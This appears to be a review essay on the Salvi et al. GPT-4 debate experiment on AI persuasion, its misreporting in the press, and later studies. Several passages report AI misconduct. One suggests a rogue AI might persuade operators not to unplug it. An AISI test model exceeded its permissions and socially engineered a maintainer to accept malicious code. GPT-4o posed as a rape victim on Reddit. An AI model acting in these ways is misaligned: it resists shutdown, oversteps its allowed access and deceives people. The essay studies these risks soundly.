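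The debate format may better explain why Salvi et al.'s results differ from Hackenburg et al.'s. Salvi et al. assigned sides at random, so what participants wrote did not reliably reveal what they believed. The profile, especially the participant's party, may have been GPT-4's best clue. In Hackenburg et al.'s conversations, people spoke for themselves, so a model without a profile could learn their objections during the conversation. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left room for few arguments and made choosing the right one more important. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them.

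The extra instruction to persuade in the personalized prompt may also have contributed. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to persuade whether or not it had a profile, and Hackenburg and colleagues did the same with their models, so the instruction could not explain any advantage of personalization in those experiments.

Chance probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. With 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the profile's estimated benefit had to reach about 5.7 pp to count as significant. If the true effect was 0.43 pp, the experiment had less than a 4% chance of finding a significant benefit, and any significant estimate would have been at least 13 times too large. Even if the true effect was 2 pp, the chance was only about 10%, and a significant estimate would have been nearly three times too large. The estimate of 6 pp is only just above the threshold, and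 its interval includes 0.43 pp, so the two sets of results are compatible if the profile's real effect in the debates was much smaller than estimated.

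## How has the result been cited, and do later studies bear it out?

People cite the debate experiment as evidence that AI can out-persuade people and that personal data is the reason. Later research strongly supports the first claim, at least for short text conversations, but gives much less support to the second. Reporters and the journal's publisher overstated the result, and at least one outlet took it as a sign that an AI could persuade its operators not to unplug it.

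### How the figures changed in retelling

The news site DailyAI, in its coverage of the 2024 preprint, called personalized GPT-4 "81.7% more likely to convince" people than a human opponent, mistaking an increase in odds for an increase in probability. "Convince" is also too strong, since participants moved only 0.14 points toward personalized GPT-4 on a five-point scale.

When the final version came out in May 2025, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Human Behaviour*, described the 64.4% figure in two incompatible ways. Its press release, which appears in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, first describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans "64% of the time" and later as "64.4% more persuasive". The second description is wrong because the figure is a probability, and two equally good persuaders would each score 50%.

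The first reading omits the condition that ties don't count, and ties occur easily on a five-point scale. If a third of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in about 43% of all comparisons and the human in about 24%. *Reason* also omitted the condition. Dolan kept it in July 2025, but described the figure as the share of debates in which the AI "performed better" than a human, although no participant debated both.

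Some of the confusion started with Salvi and colleagues, who wrote in the preprint's abstract that GPT-4 without personal information "still outperforms humans", and then that the difference was not significant (P = 0.31). In the final version, with almost the same data, they changed "outperforms" to "on par".

### Who called it superhuman?

Dolan's article is headlined with a quote from Francesco Salvi, the study's first author, that AI's "superhuman persuasiveness" is a reality. He called this his main take-home message and described the 64% figure as "a landslide".

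The experiment can't show that GPT-4 is "superhuman" at persuasion in the usual sense of the word. Its opponents were ordinary paid participants with a few minutes to type, and it did significantly better than them only when it had a profile. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) uses a much more demanding definition, under which an AI must be meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, for example better than a top politician in person or a top diplomat in negotiation.

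Salvi told Dolan that it was still unclear whether GPT-4 would do as well in ordinary online discussion, and that there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections. But he also imagined "armies of bots" targeting undecided voters. The published paper contains a similar warning, which Reason quotes, about malicious actors using people's digital traces to build chatbots that adapt to each target. These predictions concern systems with far more data than the six facts GPT-4 received.

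Researchers have generally cited the experiment more narrowly than reporters have. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, cite it as evidence that some AI systems may approach or surpass the persuasiveness of lay people recruited online. Hölbling and colleagues, however, list it among the "overoptimistic narratives" that their meta-analysis contradicts.

### Does AI out-persuade people?

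The December 2025 meta-analysis estimates that near-zero average difference fairly precisely (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). It covers 17,422 participants, and Hölbling and colleagues count 600 of them from Salvi et al.'s experiment. Five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write static messages, and its newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average mostly describes models that are now several generations old.

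Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. No single factor explained these differences. But when they analyzed the model, topic and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in static messages.

That last estimate depends heavily on Salvi et al.'s experiment. GPT-4 is the only model that the meta-analysis covers in both formats, and both of its conversational results come from those debates. In one of the two, GPT-4 had a profile of its opponent. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined analysis may overfit because it estimates six coefficients from 12 results.

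The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are much better evidence about recent models. In the first three, participants in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the human persuaders got progressively more help:

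| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
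| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions of 4 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching sessions, debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small and not statistically significant (P = 0.20). None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

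The researchers then limited the AI to a message length and speed similar to the debaters'. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89), better than the number of accurate claims did.

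This is strong evidence that recent AI systems are more persuasive than people in text conversations, but it doesn't show that personal data is the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their 2025 research. In that research, personal data added less than half a point.

If the effect in the 2024 debates was real, though, the amount of text GPT-4 wrote can't explain it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

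The slowed-down AI matched coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points, while ordinary participants moved them by 4.7. So an AI that writes short messages can probably still beat the kind of people GPT-4 faced, although this compares groups from different experiments. The result makes personalized GPT-4's lead over human debaters easier to believe, but it gives no evidence on whether the profile produced that lead.

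### Could AI talk people into giving up power?

DailyAI ended its article on the preprint by suggesting that a rogue AI, if persuasive enough, might convince its operators not to unplug it, which is the remedy people often propose. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a broader argument, in which an AI tries to influence a leader and also the leader's allies, constituents and social media.

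A ten-minute debate between paid strangers is a long way from either scenario. To get from one to the other, several more things would have to be true:

- the people with power would have to be willing to listen
- the change would have to last until they made the decision
- it would have to work on views and interests that they hold firmly
- it would have to survive other people, and other AI systems, arguing against it
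- they would have to act on it, not just give a different answer in a survey.

Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the debate, so the best evidence on whether changes last comes from other studies. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Some changes last better, as in a 2024 study described by Reason in which conversations with an AI cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. But keeping someone persuaded for a year would probably take repeated conversations.

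In these experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who began relatively opposed to the policy (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement) than among those who began relatively favorable (3.7 points at the 75th), though the second group had less room to move. Knowing more about the issue reduced the lead only slightly, from 7.0 points to 5.4. However, opposing a policy in a survey is very different from opposing it when your career, party or army depends on your not changing your mind.

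None of these experiments had two persuaders competing for the same person. Participants in Salvi et al.'s debates argued back, but for a randomly assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a real dispute can use the best systems, the advantage may pass to the companies that build them and decide which positions the systems argue for. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is skeptical that a second AI would help much, because it might not catch the first one's lies.

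There is some evidence that AI can change what people do. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also a small request. The researchers note earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. The method that changes opinions most may therefore not be the most worrying one.

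### The case for concern

Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, uses a much broader definition of persuasion than the one in these experiments. It includes lying, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and changing what people believe about each other. For example, a general who would never be argued into supporting a coup might join one, without changing their opinion of it, after becoming convinced that all the other generals already had.

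Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that manipulators can ignore. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o sometimes pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counselor. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users, although people who post there are unusually willing to listen.

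The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen something closer to the dangerous case in its own testing. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond what it was allowed to do while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The model used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An AI in that position needs only a single approval from one person, so neither the fading of persuasive effects nor the difficulty of reaching millions of voters offers much protection.

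I think this is the best reason for concern, and it has little to do with Salvi et al.'s experiment. Linch's evidence includes the experiment through the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, whose seven studies point to rough equality between AI and people. Linch forecasts superhuman AI persuasion but doesn't think it exists yet. In the December essay, Linch places current systems between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, and between the median person and professionals in the real world.

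### The case for doubt

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is the easy part, getting somebody's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. His evidence on persuasion comes mainly from the larger experiments of 2025 and 2026, and he notes that personalization had little effect in them.

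The need to get people's attention adds to the cost of persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, they estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning.

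In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. The immediate effect in Hackenburg et al.'s experiments was 12.9 points. Even if everyone who replied had moved by that much, the average effect across all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

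The election result is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated ad is not a conversation. The low response rate is stronger evidence, but it comes from one campaign, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using these texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli's argument draws on Salvi et al.'s debates through the meta-analysis, but he reads too much into it. He uses it to explain why newer models are pulling ahead, but in its combined analysis Claude 3 models did worse than GPT-4, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.

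The most direct test of whether laboratory results hold in ordinary use is a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

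The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

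Their result fits the view that attention is the main obstacle. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, and most people rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might do better, though its users would be more likely to notice the persuasion. This bears fairly directly on Salvi et al.'s experiment, because its participants had already agreed to spend ten minutes reading and answering an opponent's arguments.
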